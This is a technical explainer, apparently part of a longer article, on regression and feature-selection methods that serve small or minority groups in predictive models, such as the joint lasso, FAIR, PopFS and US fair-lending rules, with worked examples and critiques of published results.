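Estimating group membership is especially hard for a minority. In the example, the best possible guess from x alone would be right for 93% of people but would recognise only 46% of minority members. Lin and Booth prove that 95% accuracy is guaranteed if the group averages are about 3.3 standard deviations apart for two equal groups, or 4.3 for a 10% minority. Even 95% accuracy may not be enough for a 10% minority, since calling everyone a majority member would be right 90% of the time. Lin and Booth assume that the true groups are known in their formulas for the loss of predictive power, and leave the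 effect of wrong guesses to future work.

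## Regression methods that give small groups their own coefficients

To recover a pattern that the model never learned, a builder has to find out which features relate differently to the outcome in which groups, and then let their coefficients differ between those groups. Excluding or rebuilding a suspect feature can't recover the pattern.

### Searching for features that work differently in a subgroup

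Chang and colleagues, who trained a separate model for one subgroup of COMPAS defendants, found that subgroup with an automated search for feature importance disparity. This is the difference between a feature's influence on predictions in a subgroup and its influence in the whole population. In the version behind most of their results,

disparity = |average importance in the subgroup − average importance in the population|

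A feature's importance for one person measures how much the feature affected that person's prediction. SHAP, for instance, divides each prediction among the features using Shapley values, while LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for similar inputs.

Checking every subgroup soon becomes impossible. If there are 20 yes-or-no traits, and a subgroup can require a yes, require a no or ignore each one, there are about 3.5 billion subgroups. Chang and colleagues search more selectively:

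1. They train a model and calculate the feature's importance for each person.
2. They set limits on the subgroup's size, such as 5% to 10% of the population. Without a minimum, the search could settle on a few people with extreme values.
3. They look for a formula, based only on sensitive attributes, that picks out people for whom the feature's importance is unusually high or low.
4. If the resulting subgroup is too large or too small, they increase the penalty for breaking that limit and search again.
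5. They keep the subgroup with the largest disparity that meets the limits, and measure the disparity again on people whose records they held back.

The search found large disparities in all four datasets. In US census data, age was on average 225 times as important for one subgroup, defined mainly by marital status, as for everyone. The ratio is so large partly because age had almost no importance overall. In about half of the comparisons, combining traits revealed a larger disparity than any single trait did. Only a few features in each dataset had large disparities, so an analyst has a short list to investigate.

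Chang and colleagues note that a large disparity may only reflect a correlation between the feature and the traits that define the subgroup, so it doesn't prove that a model is unfair. Subgroup descriptions can also mislead. One subgroup contained 5% of COMPAS defendants, and its main defining trait was being Native American. But Native Americans make up less than 1% of that dataset, so most of the subgroup must be other people.

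Because SHAP and LIME describe the trained model, they show no disparity for a feature that the lasso has dropped. Chang and colleagues also tested a regression version, which fits coefficients separately to the subgroup and to the whole population and compares them. In the earlier lasso example, the coefficient would be 2 in the subgroup and 0.2 in the whole population, so this version would find the pattern.

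### From one model to separate models

Once a builder knows that a feature works differently in a group, there are several ways to include the difference.

| Approach | What can differ between groups | Main risk for a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | Nothing | The majority's pattern determines its predictions |
| Pooled model with a group indicator | The starting level, but no feature's effect | The same, apart from the group's average |
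| Joint lasso or FAIR | Every coefficient, at a cost | The result depends on how the builder sets the penalties |
| Separate models | Every coefficient, freely | There may be too few records to estimate them |

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, proposed training a separate model for each group and using data from other groups when a group has too little of its own. In their experiments, this reduced the loss on some datasets and for some sensitive attributes. The joint lasso and FAIR share data between groups within a single regression.

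### The joint lasso

Dondelinger and Mukherjee (2018), in *The joint lasso*, give every group its own list of coefficients, and choose all the lists together to minimise

sum over groups k of [(1/n_k) × (sum of squared errors in group k) + lambda × (sum of |b_k|)] + gamma × sum over pairs of groups of [t × (sum of squared differences between their coefficients)]

- The first term is the group's average squared error. Dividing by the group's size, n_k, gives a group of 100 as much total weight as a group of 10,000.
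- The second term is the usual sparsity penalty, applied to each group's coefficients, b_k. A feature can drop out of one group's list and stay in another's.
- The third term penalises differences between groups. With a gamma of zero there is no sharing, and a very large gamma forces the groups to have nearly the same coefficients.
- The weight t lets the builder encourage more similarity between particular pairs of groups. By default it is 1 for every pair.

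Dondelinger and Mukherjee also offer a version that penalises absolute differences, which can make two groups' coefficients exactly equal.

In the lasso example, the feature has a slope of 2 in a 10% minority and 0 in the majority. The next table shows the joint lasso's results for this example, assuming plenty of data. Lambda is 0.5 here, which is equivalent to the earlier 0.25 because the joint lasso formula doesn't halve the squared errors.

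| Method | Majority's slope | Minority's slope | Majority's error | Minority's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled lasso | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Joint lasso, gamma = 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Joint lasso, gamma = 1 | 0.42 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Joint lasso, very large gamma | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.56 | 2.56 |

When gamma is zero, the minority's effect only has to exceed 0.25 to stay in the model, compared with 2.5 in the pooled lasso. Raising gamma makes predictions worse for both groups here, because their slopes differ and there is enough data to estimate each one. Raising it helps when the groups are similar and data are scarce. Model builders usually can't tell in advance which case applies, so Dondelinger and Mukherjee choose gamma by cross-validation.

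In a simulation with nine groups, 200 features and only 250 records in total, the joint lasso did better than both pooled and separate models when some of the groups shared coefficients, and it still performed well when all or none did. However, the errors were weighted by group size, so the results give little information about the smallest groups.

On real data, the gains varied. The joint lasso predicted the rate of cognitive decline in 767 people better than a pooled model did, with the largest improvement for those who already had Alzheimer's disease. Separate models did very badly. The improvement was modest for 2,393 patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system. The squared-difference version predicted how cancer cells respond to drugs at least as well as a pooled model for most of the 24 drugs tested.

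Dondelinger and Mukherjee used the same lambda and gamma for every group. They suggest that when group sizes differ greatly, these values may need to depend on group size, and the sharing between groups may need to work differently in each direction.

### FAIR

Smolyak and colleagues designed FAIR (Functionally Adaptive Interaction Regularization) for very unequal groups. The builder picks a large group as the base, then adds an interaction term for every feature in every other group. FAIR minimises

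(1/n_1) × (sum of squared errors in the base group, using b_1) + sum over the other groups of [(1/n_k) × (sum of squared errors in group k, using b_1 + b_k)] + sum over all groups of [lambda_k × (sum of |b_k|)]

Here b_1 holds the base group's coefficients, and b_k holds group k's adjustments to them. If an adjustment is zero, the group shares the base coefficient. Dividing by group size works as in the joint lasso. The main change is a separate penalty for each group, lambda_k, which lets a builder allow more adjustments for one group without letting more noise into another's coefficients.

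In the lasso example, penalties of 0.5 on both the shared and the minority-specific coefficients give the minority a slope of 1.75. Lowering only the minority-specific penalty to 0.1 raises that slope to 1.95 and leaves the majority's at zero. Lowering only the shared penalty instead gives the majority a slope of 0.2 for a feature that is irrelevant to it. This happens because the two groups have equal weight and the minority's effect is now penalized less in the shared coefficient than in the minority's own.

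Smolyak and colleagues first tested FAIR on simulated groups of 300 and 100 people. Of 30 features, 20 had no effect. The other ten had coefficients of 1 in the large group. In the small group, seven of the ten coefficients were also 1 and the other three were 3. FAIR predicted the small group's outcomes better than separate models, and much better than a pooled model with a group indicator.

A pooled model is easy to beat in the simulation. With unlimited data, a pooled regression would estimate each of the three coefficients that differ between the groups as 1.5, which adds 6.75 to the small group's error, compared with 1 from noise. A group indicator wouldn't help, because the groups have the same average outcome. A separate, unpenalized regression on 100 people would add only about 0.4. Most of the improvement over the pooled model therefore comes from letting the coefficients differ,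 and sharing data between the groups can reduce the error only a little further.

The joint lasso did nearly as well as FAIR in almost every simulation, and the difference was often within the margin of error. FAIR had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 1 second per run compared with 19 for the joint lasso. FAIR also works with the existing glmnet package.

The second test used records of diabetic patients in US hospitals to predict how long they would stay. Smolyak and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 patients admitted mainly for respiratory problems and 200 admitted mainly for injuries, and repeated this with 250 random samples. FAIR had the lowest error for injury patients, ahead of the joint lasso, but not for respiratory patients. Most of the injury group's adjustments were zero. One exception was the adjustment for arriving by transfer, which predicted a longer stay for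 injury patients but not for respiratory patients.

Smolyak and colleagues tuned every method to work best for the small group. That makes the comparison fair, but a builder who tuned FAIR for average error might get less benefit. The researchers suggest a separate model for the large group if its predictions matter too. The groups were defined by diagnosis, which hospitals record routinely and which has an obvious connection to length of stay. The records included race and gender, but the paper reports no results for groups defined by either, so the test doesn't show how much FAIR would help a demographic minority.

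### Unstable coefficients in small groups

Giving groups equal weight also gives chance patterns in the small groups more influence. In the hospital test, each injury patient counted ten times as much as each respiratory patient. A separate penalty can control that influence, but the builder has to set it using the same few records.

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, ask when separate models are safe. They require each group's model to be at least as accurate for that group as a pooled model, and at least as accurate as any other group's model. They proved that models meeting both conditions in the training data will also meet them on new cases, with high probability, if each group has enough records. The number required is

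[64 × ln(number of possible rules) + 4 × ln(2 × (number of groups)² / chance of failure)] / (smallest accuracy advantage)²

With 1,000 possible rules, four groups, a 5% chance of failure and an advantage of 10 percentage points, each group would need about 47,000 people. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer may be enough in practice, but halving the advantage always quadruples the number of people required.

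Their practical method starts with one model and splits the population by one attribute at a time, training a model for each part. It then checks each set of models on held-back records and discards any set that makes a group's predictions significantly worse than the alternatives. The table compares this method with fitting a separate logistic regression to every group. A "violation" means that a group did better on test data with the pooled model or another group's model than with its own, by a statistically significant margin. The largest gain is the most that any group improved over a pooled model, in percentage points.

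| Prediction task | Groups | Separate regressions: violations | Separate regressions: largest gain | Selective splitting: models used | Selective splitting: violations | Selective splitting: largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 12 | 1 | 17.6 | 9 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Sleep apnea | 6 | 0 | 13.7 | 2 | 0 | 30.8 |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 6 | 3 | 11.5 | 2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |
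| Violent crime (COMPAS) | 6 | 0 | 13.6 | 6 | 0 | 14.4 |

Selective splitting avoided detectable harm on all five tasks, but on rearrest it also lost most of the largest gain. It can also miss substantial harm in small groups. Suppose a split corrects two predictions in a group of 50 but makes seven correct ones wrong, which lowers the group's accuracy by ten points. With six groups and two models, the method runs 12 tests and adjusts for that number, so it would not detect this harm and would allow the split. Ustun and colleagues mention a stricter alternative that requires evidence of a benefit before splitting, but few small groups would have enough data to show one.

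### When group membership isn't recorded

All these methods need a person's group label to make a prediction. If the label is sometimes wrong, the benefit shrinks and predictions for other groups get worse. In the lasso example, suppose a model has the correct slope for each group, but 10% of the labels in each group are wrong. Both groups then have an error of 1.4, down from 5 for the minority and up from 1 for the majority. The average error is no better than when the lasso dropped the feature.

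Model builders can sometimes infer groups from the data. *Regularized joint mixture models* (2019) describes a method for finding hidden groups from the features and their relationship with the outcome, then making group-specific predictions for new people from their features alone. The groups it finds need not match race, sex or any other category a regulator might ask about. If the minority's features look like everyone else's, the method can't use a new person's features to determine which group's coefficients to apply.

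People can also report their own group, but they need a reason to do so. In *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022), that reason is a more accurate prediction. If a group would get more accurate predictions by withholding the information or misreporting it, its members have an incentive to do that.

### When using group membership makes predictions worse

In an example from Suriyakumar and colleagues, adding age and sex to a logistic regression that screens for sleep apnea lowered its overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. For women under 30, error fell from 38.1% to 26.8%, but it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. One-hot columns for age and sex can only add a fixed amount to the score for each trait, so they can't represent a risk that is high for women and for young people in general but low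 for young women.

Feature selection can also determine which group benefits. In another of their examples, a model may use group membership and only one of two features. Group A has 60 people and group B has 75. The last two rows are calculated from the same data.

| Model | A's mistakes | B's mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature, without group membership | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| First feature and group membership | 20 | 5 | 25 |
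| Second feature and group membership | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Each group uses its own better feature | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Separate models with both features | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A builder who minimises total error picks the first feature, and group A gains nothing from revealing its membership. The one-feature limit causes this, since separate models that used both features would make no mistakes.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested three ways of using group attributes on six medical datasets and found none that was safe on all of them. With logistic regression and one-hot columns, at least one group had a significant violation in error rate on four of the six datasets. Training separate models for each group removed every violation on one dataset, but on another it raised the error by 10% for HIV-positive patients over 30.

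In another test, models predicted deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Adding race and sex lowered the overall test error by 1.4 points. The error fell by 8.1 points for white men but rose by 2.7 for Black men and 1.9 for men of other races. The simplest remedy is to use the model without race and sex for those two groups.

A separate model would have helped Black men more, lowering their error by 15.6 points compared with the model without race and sex. For Black women, the reduction was 33.1 points. These estimates are uncertain because the test set had only about 400 patients across six groups. But they suggest that including race made predictions worse for Black men because the shared model could change only their starting level. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend using race in a clinical model only when there is evidence of a gain, while still collecting it to check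 the model's performance for each group.

### What US credit rules allow

Ustun and colleagues argue that using sensitive attributes can be acceptable in medicine, where the aim is to do the best for each patient, but that equal treatment is a more suitable standard for hiring and sentencing. In US lending, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its section on credit scoring, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction unless another law permits it. This rules out group indicators, interaction terms and separate models based on these traits.

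The rules for age are looser. A statistically sound scoring system may use age if it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. The CFPB's commentary describes a system with one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger, using features that are predictive for them, and another for everyone else. A lender can therefore use a separate scorecard to recover a pattern found only among young borrowers, but can't do this for a pattern found only among women.

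The CFPB changed other parts of the regulation in a final rule issued on April 22, 2026. According to its summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group. It also barred lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes. The changes took effect on July 21, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office.

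A lender can still break the rules with a neutral feature if it uses the feature as a proxy to intentionally help or harm a protected group. In the earlier savings-club example, a lender could probably use the club record because it predicts repayment, but not because it would increase minority approvals.

These rules may change again. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to challenge the rollback (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

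States can also set their own standards. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, describes lenders' argument that New Jersey's rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. A lender could avoid that conflict by looking for features that work better for everyone, or by fitting separate models to groups defined by unprotected traits, such as first-time borrowers. But those separate models would recover a racial minority's pattern only as far as the unprotected trait explains it.

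## Selecting one feature set for several populations

A separate model for each group can use only the data that has been collected. When a hospital system writes one short questionnaire for all its clinics, or a manufacturer decides which sensors to build into a product, that choice limits every model fitted later. The joint lasso and FAIR let each group keep different features, but this doesn't help when all groups must share the same short questionnaire or set of sensors.

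Developers often start with a long list of questions and cut it down. Swaroop and colleagues give the example of the PHQ, a mental health survey with 26 items that clinics usually shorten to nine or two. Suppose the builder can keep k features, and each population, such as a clinic's patients or a state's residents, will then fit its own model to them. The aim is to choose the set S of k features that minimises

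max over populations i of [loss of the best model that population i can fit using only S]

Group-robust training also focuses on the worst-served group, but it produces a single model that all groups share. Here the populations share only the list of features, so the same feature can raise the prediction in one population and lower it in another.

As with wrappers, there are too many possible lists to try them all, and here each one requires a new model in every population.

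### Adding noise to each feature

Swaroop and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice with a gradual one, in which a feature can be partly included. Multiplying a feature by 0.5 wouldn't achieve this, because a model could undo the change by doubling its coefficient. They add random noise instead:

z_j = x_j + noise with variance v_j

A variance of zero leaves feature j intact, and a very large one hides it. Because the variances can change smoothly, a computer can adjust them all together instead of testing lists of features one by one.

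The method judges the noise levels by the best possible prediction from the noisy features, so the builder doesn't have to decide in advance what type of model each population will use. The mean squared error of that prediction is the average variance of the outcome y among people with the same noisy readings. If m(x) is the best prediction from all the original features, the error has two parts:

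error = (average variance of y given x) + (average variance of m(x) given z)

Noise affects only the second part. The builder can therefore fit a full model once in each population to estimate m(x), then measure how much the noise obscures the model's predictions.

To measure this, the method estimates m(x) for a set of noisy readings by averaging the full model's predictions for people on record. Each person's prediction gets a weight proportional to

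exp(−½ × sum over features of (x_j − z_j)² / v_j)

Suppose the only feature has a noisy reading of 1, and two people on record have values of 1 and 3, with predictions of 10 and 20. If the noise variance is 1, their weights are 88% and 12%, and the estimate is 11.2. If the variance is 100, the weights are almost equal and the estimate is about 15, so the feature barely helps distinguish the two people.

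The computer repeatedly adjusts the variances to reduce the loss of whichever population is worst off, while a small penalty pushes the total noise up. The builder then keeps the k features with the least noise. However, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) point out in *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* that noise levels that work well together don't necessarily identify the best k features to keep without noise.

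Swaroop and colleagues also create a problem when they simplify the objective by dropping terms that the noise doesn't affect. For outcomes with a mean of zero, this leaves the variance that the noisy features explain in each population. But the dropped terms can differ between populations, so dropping them can change which population counts as the worst. Suppose the outcome's variance is 100 in one population and 10 in another, and the features explain 50 and 9 of it. The errors are 50 and 1, yet the simplified objective treats the second population as worse off because 9 is less than 50. Standardising the outcome within each population avoids this. The errors that Swaroop and colleagues report for their synthetic data are consistent with their having standardised it.

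### Effects that cancel when pooled

The first synthetic dataset has three populations and 15 features, four of which have no effect on anyone.

| Population | Share of records | Outcome, apart from a little noise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8X0 + 6X1 − 4X2 + 3X3 + 2X4 |
| B | 35% | −8X0 − 6X1 + 4X2 − 3X3 − 2X4 + 8X5 + 6X6 |
| C | 25% | 10X7 + 8X8 + 6X9 − 5X10 |

X0 has an effect of 8 in A and −8 in B, which together make up 75% of the records, and no feature has a stronger effect in either. Because the signs are opposite, its pooled effect is only 0.4 × 8 − 0.35 × 8 = 0.4, which ranks seventh. X7 matters only in C, but its pooled effect is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. The five largest pooled effects belong to X5, X6, X7, X8 and X9. None of these has any effect in A, the largest population, so a model that used only these five would have no useful features for A.

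The next table gives the share of the outcome's variance that each list leaves unexplained. The figures come from the formulas above and closely match the errors that Swaroop and colleagues report.

| Features kept | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X5, X6, X7, X8, X9 (ordinary pooled lasso) | 100% | 56% | 11% |
| X0, X5, X6, X7, X8 (pooled lasso that gives more weight to populations with high error) | 50% | 28% | 27% |
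| X0, X1, X5, X7, X8 (noise method) | 22% | 28% | 27% |

No other list of five features has a lower error in its worst population. The builder can find this list without a worst-case objective by calculating the share of variance each feature explains in each population, taking a simple average across the three populations, and choosing the five features with the highest averages. Most of the benefit comes from measuring each feature within each population before combining the results.

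The noise method was less reliable in other tests. When Swaroop and colleagues added 35 irrelevant features to this dataset, the method left 58% of the variance unexplained in B, while the reweighted lasso's worst result was 42%, in A. Another synthetic dataset had ten useful features. When only five features could be selected, the noise method had an error of 60% in its worst population, compared with 47% for the ordinary pooled lasso. When ten could be selected, the noise method still had an error of 13% in one population, where the ordinary lasso's error was below 1%.

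### Choosing how much the worst-served population counts

Lyu and colleagues' method, PopFS, searches over whole features. It first fits a "teacher" model in each population using every available feature. To evaluate a shorter list of features, it fits a model to that list in each population and measures how closely the predictions match the teacher's. Comparing predictions with the teacher's rather than with real outcomes leaves out most of the noise that no feature list can remove.

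How reliable the comparison is depends on the teacher's accuracy. Lyu and colleagues proved that if the teacher's predictions have a root-mean-square difference of e from the best possible ones, the measured error of any list can be wrong by up to e on the same scale. Two lists are certain to be ranked correctly only if their true errors differ by more than 2e. Small populations usually have the least accurate teachers, so their rankings are the least reliable.

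PopFS then calculates each population's gain, u, which is the proportional reduction in loss compared with predicting the same value for everyone. It combines the gains into a single welfare score using a power mean:

welfare = [sum over populations of (weight × u^α)]^(1/α)

The builder chooses α. Setting it to 1 gives the ordinary average, 0 gives the geometric mean (as a limit of the formula), and −1 gives the harmonic mean. As α falls further, the score approaches the smallest gain. The table compares three invented lists for two equally weighted populations.

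| List | Gains | α = 1 | α = 0 | α = −1 | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 and 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.50 and 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| R | 0.40 and 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

P has the highest average, and R has the highest minimum. Q scores highest when α is 0 or −1, because it helps the worse-off population a great deal and lowers the other population's result less than R does. Under list P, a small gain for the worse-off population counts 8 times as much as the same gain for the other when α is 0, and 64 times as much when α is −1.

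By default, every population has the same weight whatever its size, as in the joint lasso, so small populations get some protection even when α is 1.

### Screening and swapping

When there are thousands of candidate features, PopFS first shortens the list it will search. It scores each feature by calculating its covariance with the teacher's predictions in every population, squaring the covariances, averaging them and taking the square root. Squaring prevents effects with opposite signs in different populations from cancelling. In the synthetic example, X0 scores √((8² + 8² + 0²) / 3) = 6.5 and X7 scores √(10² / 3) = 5.8, so X0 moves from seventh place to first.

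A feature that matters in only one population is still at a disadvantage. With 43 populations, its score is its effect in that population divided by about 6.6. This screen can also discard a feature that is useful only in combination with another, so Lyu and colleagues recommend keeping a generous number of features. A further screen fits a sparse model to all the populations together, with a penalty that tends to keep or drop each feature in all of them but lets its coefficient vary between them.

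The search starts with the k highest-ranked features and looks for improvements:

1. For each feature on the list, it considers replacing that feature with each of the remaining candidates.
2. A quick calculation estimates how much of the remaining error each replacement could explain in each population.
3. It refits the models for the most promising swaps and measures their welfare scores on validation records.
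4. It makes the best swap if the score improves by enough, then starts again.

Changing one feature at a time may miss a better list that requires changing two at once, and Lyu and colleagues don't claim to find the best possible list.

### Results with six features

Lyu and colleagues tested PopFS on eight combinations of task and population. They selected six features with each method, then trained a separate model for each population. This time they measured the gain in absolute terms, as the reduction in squared error for numerical outcomes and in the Brier score for yes-or-no outcomes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Because the gains are absolute, they are comparable only within a row. Each pair of numbers gives the average gain across populations, then the gain for the population that benefited least.

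| Task and populations | PopFS (α = 0) | Noise method | Pooled lasso | Pooled XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult), 2 sexes | 0.067 / 0.043 | 0.049 / 0.029 | 0.062 / 0.041 | 0.063 / 0.041 |
| High income (Adult), 6 race and sex groups | 0.056 / 0.021 | 0.050 / 0.019 | 0.053 / 0.020 | 0.054 / 0.020 |
| High income (Adult), 3 age groups | 0.070 / 0.021 | 0.055 / 0.018 | 0.064 / 0.019 | 0.063 / 0.020 |
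| Credit risk, 3 groups by age of credit file | 0.041 / 0.027 | 0.031 / 0.016 | 0.041 / 0.023 | 0.040 / 0.023 |
| Income, 10 US states | 0.689 / 0.530 | 0.092 / 0.049 | 0.675 / 0.529 | 0.681 / 0.525 |
| Lead in adults' blood, 3 age groups | 0.236 / 0.183 | 0.119 / 0.075 | 0.223 / 0.172 | 0.222 / 0.169 |
| Lead in children's blood, 3 age groups | 0.284 / 0.238 | 0.189 / 0.144 | 0.231 / 0.181 | 0.224 / 0.187 |
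| COVID-19 hospital admissions, 43 US states | 0.731 / 0.333 | Not finished in 24 hours | 0.667 / 0.257 | 0.617 / 0.000 |

PopFS matched or beat every other method in all 16 comparisons and took 3 to 12 minutes per task. The swaps helped most for COVID-19, where they raised the worst-served state's gain from 0.002 with screening alone to 0.333.

But the ordinary lasso was often close behind. It achieved at least 85% of PopFS's gain for the worst-served population in six of the eight rows, and about three-quarters for child lead levels and COVID-19. In the COVID-19 test, pooled XGBoost chose features that gave at least one state no benefit. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since the results are averages of three runs. On credit risk, for example, the lasso's worst-population gain of 0.023 had a standard deviation of 0.011.

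These results suggest that ordinary feature selection seldom discards a feature that is important for predicting outcomes in one of these populations. Complete cancellation, as with X0, requires strong effects in opposite directions, but a feature such as education probably predicts income in the same direction for most groups. The populations are also large, with more than 3,000 people in every one outside the Adult and COVID-19 datasets. The smallest race and sex group in Adult has 294.

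The table provides much less evidence about the harm from pooled coefficients, because each population had its own model, fitted after the selection. A pooled model can include the right feature and still predict badly for a minority, as in the earlier lasso example.

Which population is worst served also depends on the measure. In the published averages for the Adult dataset, PopFS cut the Brier score from about 0.10 to 0.06 for women and from 0.21 to 0.12 for men. Women had the smaller absolute gain, men still had the larger error, and the proportional reduction was about 43% for both.

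PopFS's lead was less consistent with ten features. Lyu and colleagues report those results for seven of the eight rows. In one of the seven, the ten-state income test, every method tied because there were only ten features to choose from. PopFS had the best worst-population gain in three of the other six. For race and sex groups in Adult, its worst-population gain was 0.004, against 0.021 for pooled XGBoost, although both figures were very uncertain. A small validation sample may be part of the reason. If a fifth of the records are held out for validation, as in the COVID-19 test, a group of 294 has only about 59, and a search that compares many swaps can easily pick one that looks good by chance.

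A builder who isn't using PopFS can check for a lost feature by fitting two models in each population, one with the short list and one with every feature. If the short-list model does much worse than the full model in only one population, the list has probably left out something useful for predictions in that population.

### One symptom panel for 43 states

In the COVID-19 experiment, models estimate a state's hospital admissions on a given day from online searches for symptoms. The 422 search signals are each measured on that day and 1, 2, 3 and 7 days earlier, giving 2,110 candidate features. The data run from April 2020 to November 2022. Lyu and colleagues trained the models on the earliest 60% of each state's records, tuned them on the next 20% and tested them on the last 20%.

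In a separate version of this test, with different settings from the table's, they varied only α. Lowering it from 1 to −1 left the average gain at about 0.64 and raised the worst state's gain from about 0.16 to 0.22. Across all eight rows of the table, lowering α from 0 to −1 raised the worst-served population's gain by about 11% on average and changed the average gain by less than 0.001. Protecting that population probably had so little effect on the average gain because many lists of six features have nearly the same average gain.

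The lower α also changed which searches the method chose. It picked the previous day's searches for low blood oxygen in every run, and more often picked searches for loss of taste from three and seven days earlier. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a wider spread of days helps because searches may precede hospital admissions by different numbers of days in different states. The delay that suits each state can then get the most weight there.

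The evidence for this gain is weak. Each state's score is based on only 145 to 190 days at the end of the period, and the lowest of 43 scores is partly due to chance. Repeating the analysis three times on the same days doesn't show whether the improvement would last into another wave of the disease.

### Conflicting results on census income

Swaroop and colleagues found that their noise method had far lower errors than pooled selection on US census income data. In Lyu and colleagues' test, which differed in several ways, the same method did far worse than an ordinary lasso.

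| | Swaroop and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Household income | Income, probably each person's own |
| Populations | 3 states | 10 states |
| Records | 5% of each state's sample | 883,984 |
| Features kept | 7 of 18 | 6 of 10 |
| Noise method | Explains 97–98.5% of the variance | Removes about 9% of the error |
| Ordinary lasso | Explains 36–43% of the variance | Removes about 67% of the error |

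Ordinary census facts can't usually predict household income with 98% accuracy in this sense, so the 18 candidates probably included a near-copy of it, such as family income. The test would then depend largely on whether a method kept that one feature. The lasso's results fit this explanation because they varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pooled XGBoost's result is harder to explain. It should have ranked a near-copy of household income first, but its seven features predicted almost nothing, so that comparison may have been faulty.

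Swaroop and colleagues also cut the list to 18 features using rankings from a random forest fitted to pooled data from all three states. That step could have removed a feature needed in only one state before their method could select it.

Their comparison methods were weak on Adult too. Predicting a low income for everyone is about 89% accurate for women and 70% for men. The five features that the ordinary lasso chose did barely better, at 90% and 72%, while the noise method's features reached 92% and 79%. In Lyu and colleagues' test on Adult, the lasso's six features reduced the average Brier score by about 40%, which is more typical of this dataset.

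Lyu and colleagues' income result is also strange, because a method that keeps six of ten features would have to choose very badly to lose nearly all the predictive information. The noise method's average gain of 0.092 had a standard deviation of 0.107, so its choices varied greatly between runs. Poor settings could be the cause. Swaroop and colleagues used different starting noise levels and learning rates for different datasets, and a builder has no simple rule for choosing them. Wilder co-wrote both papers, so the PopFS team knew the older method well, but they had more reason to tune their own.

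Lyu and colleagues' figures for the ordinary lasso are more believable, because they come from far more records and because four versions of pooled selection gave almost the same result. The noise method's very large advantage on household income probably comes from an unusual set of features and weak comparison methods. Its success on the first synthetic dataset is easier to trust, because anyone can check it by hand.

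### Keeping every feature that might be needed

PopFS and the noise method both need records from each population, but a manufacturer may not know who will use its product. In *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift*, Hanada, Akahane and colleagues (2026) ask which sensors the manufacturer can leave out without removing one that any future user needs. They assume users differ only by covariate shift, meaning the mix of feature values changes but the relationship between features and outcome stays the same.

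One method represents each possible user by reweighting the developer's records. Each record's weight can vary between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, while the total weight stays fixed. Each user fits a lasso to their reweighted records, with the same lambda, and the developer keeps every feature that any of these lassos would select.

There are infinitely many possible weightings, so the method calculates an upper limit on how strongly each feature could be associated with the remaining error under any of them. If the limit is below lambda, no user's lasso would select the feature, and the developer can safely remove it. The limit can overestimate the association, so the method may keep features that nobody needs. Hanada, Akahane and colleagues had used a similar approach in *Distributionally Robust Safe Screening* (2024) to find unnecessary records as well as features.

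The lasso in the earlier example drops the feature that matters only to a 10% minority, but would keep it if the minority's share were above 12.5%. If δ is 0.3, the possible users include one whose population is 13% minority, so the method keeps the feature for everyone.

The experiments in the 2026 paper cover much smaller shifts. Across 16 datasets, the method could remove more features when lambda was large and the allowed shift was small. But even at the largest allowed shift, the changes in weight added up to only about 1 across all the records. With 1,000 records, that is an average change of 0.1% per record. Raising a group's share from 10% to 11% requires a 10% increase in its members' weights, which is 100 times as much. For shifts of that size, the method might remove very few features.

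The reweighting method also doesn't limit how many features remain, so a manufacturer that can afford only six sensors may still have to choose among those left. Reweighting can reveal only relationships that exist in the developer's records. If a group is missing from those records, the method may remove a feature that matters for that group, and those users will then lack the sensor needed to learn the pattern.
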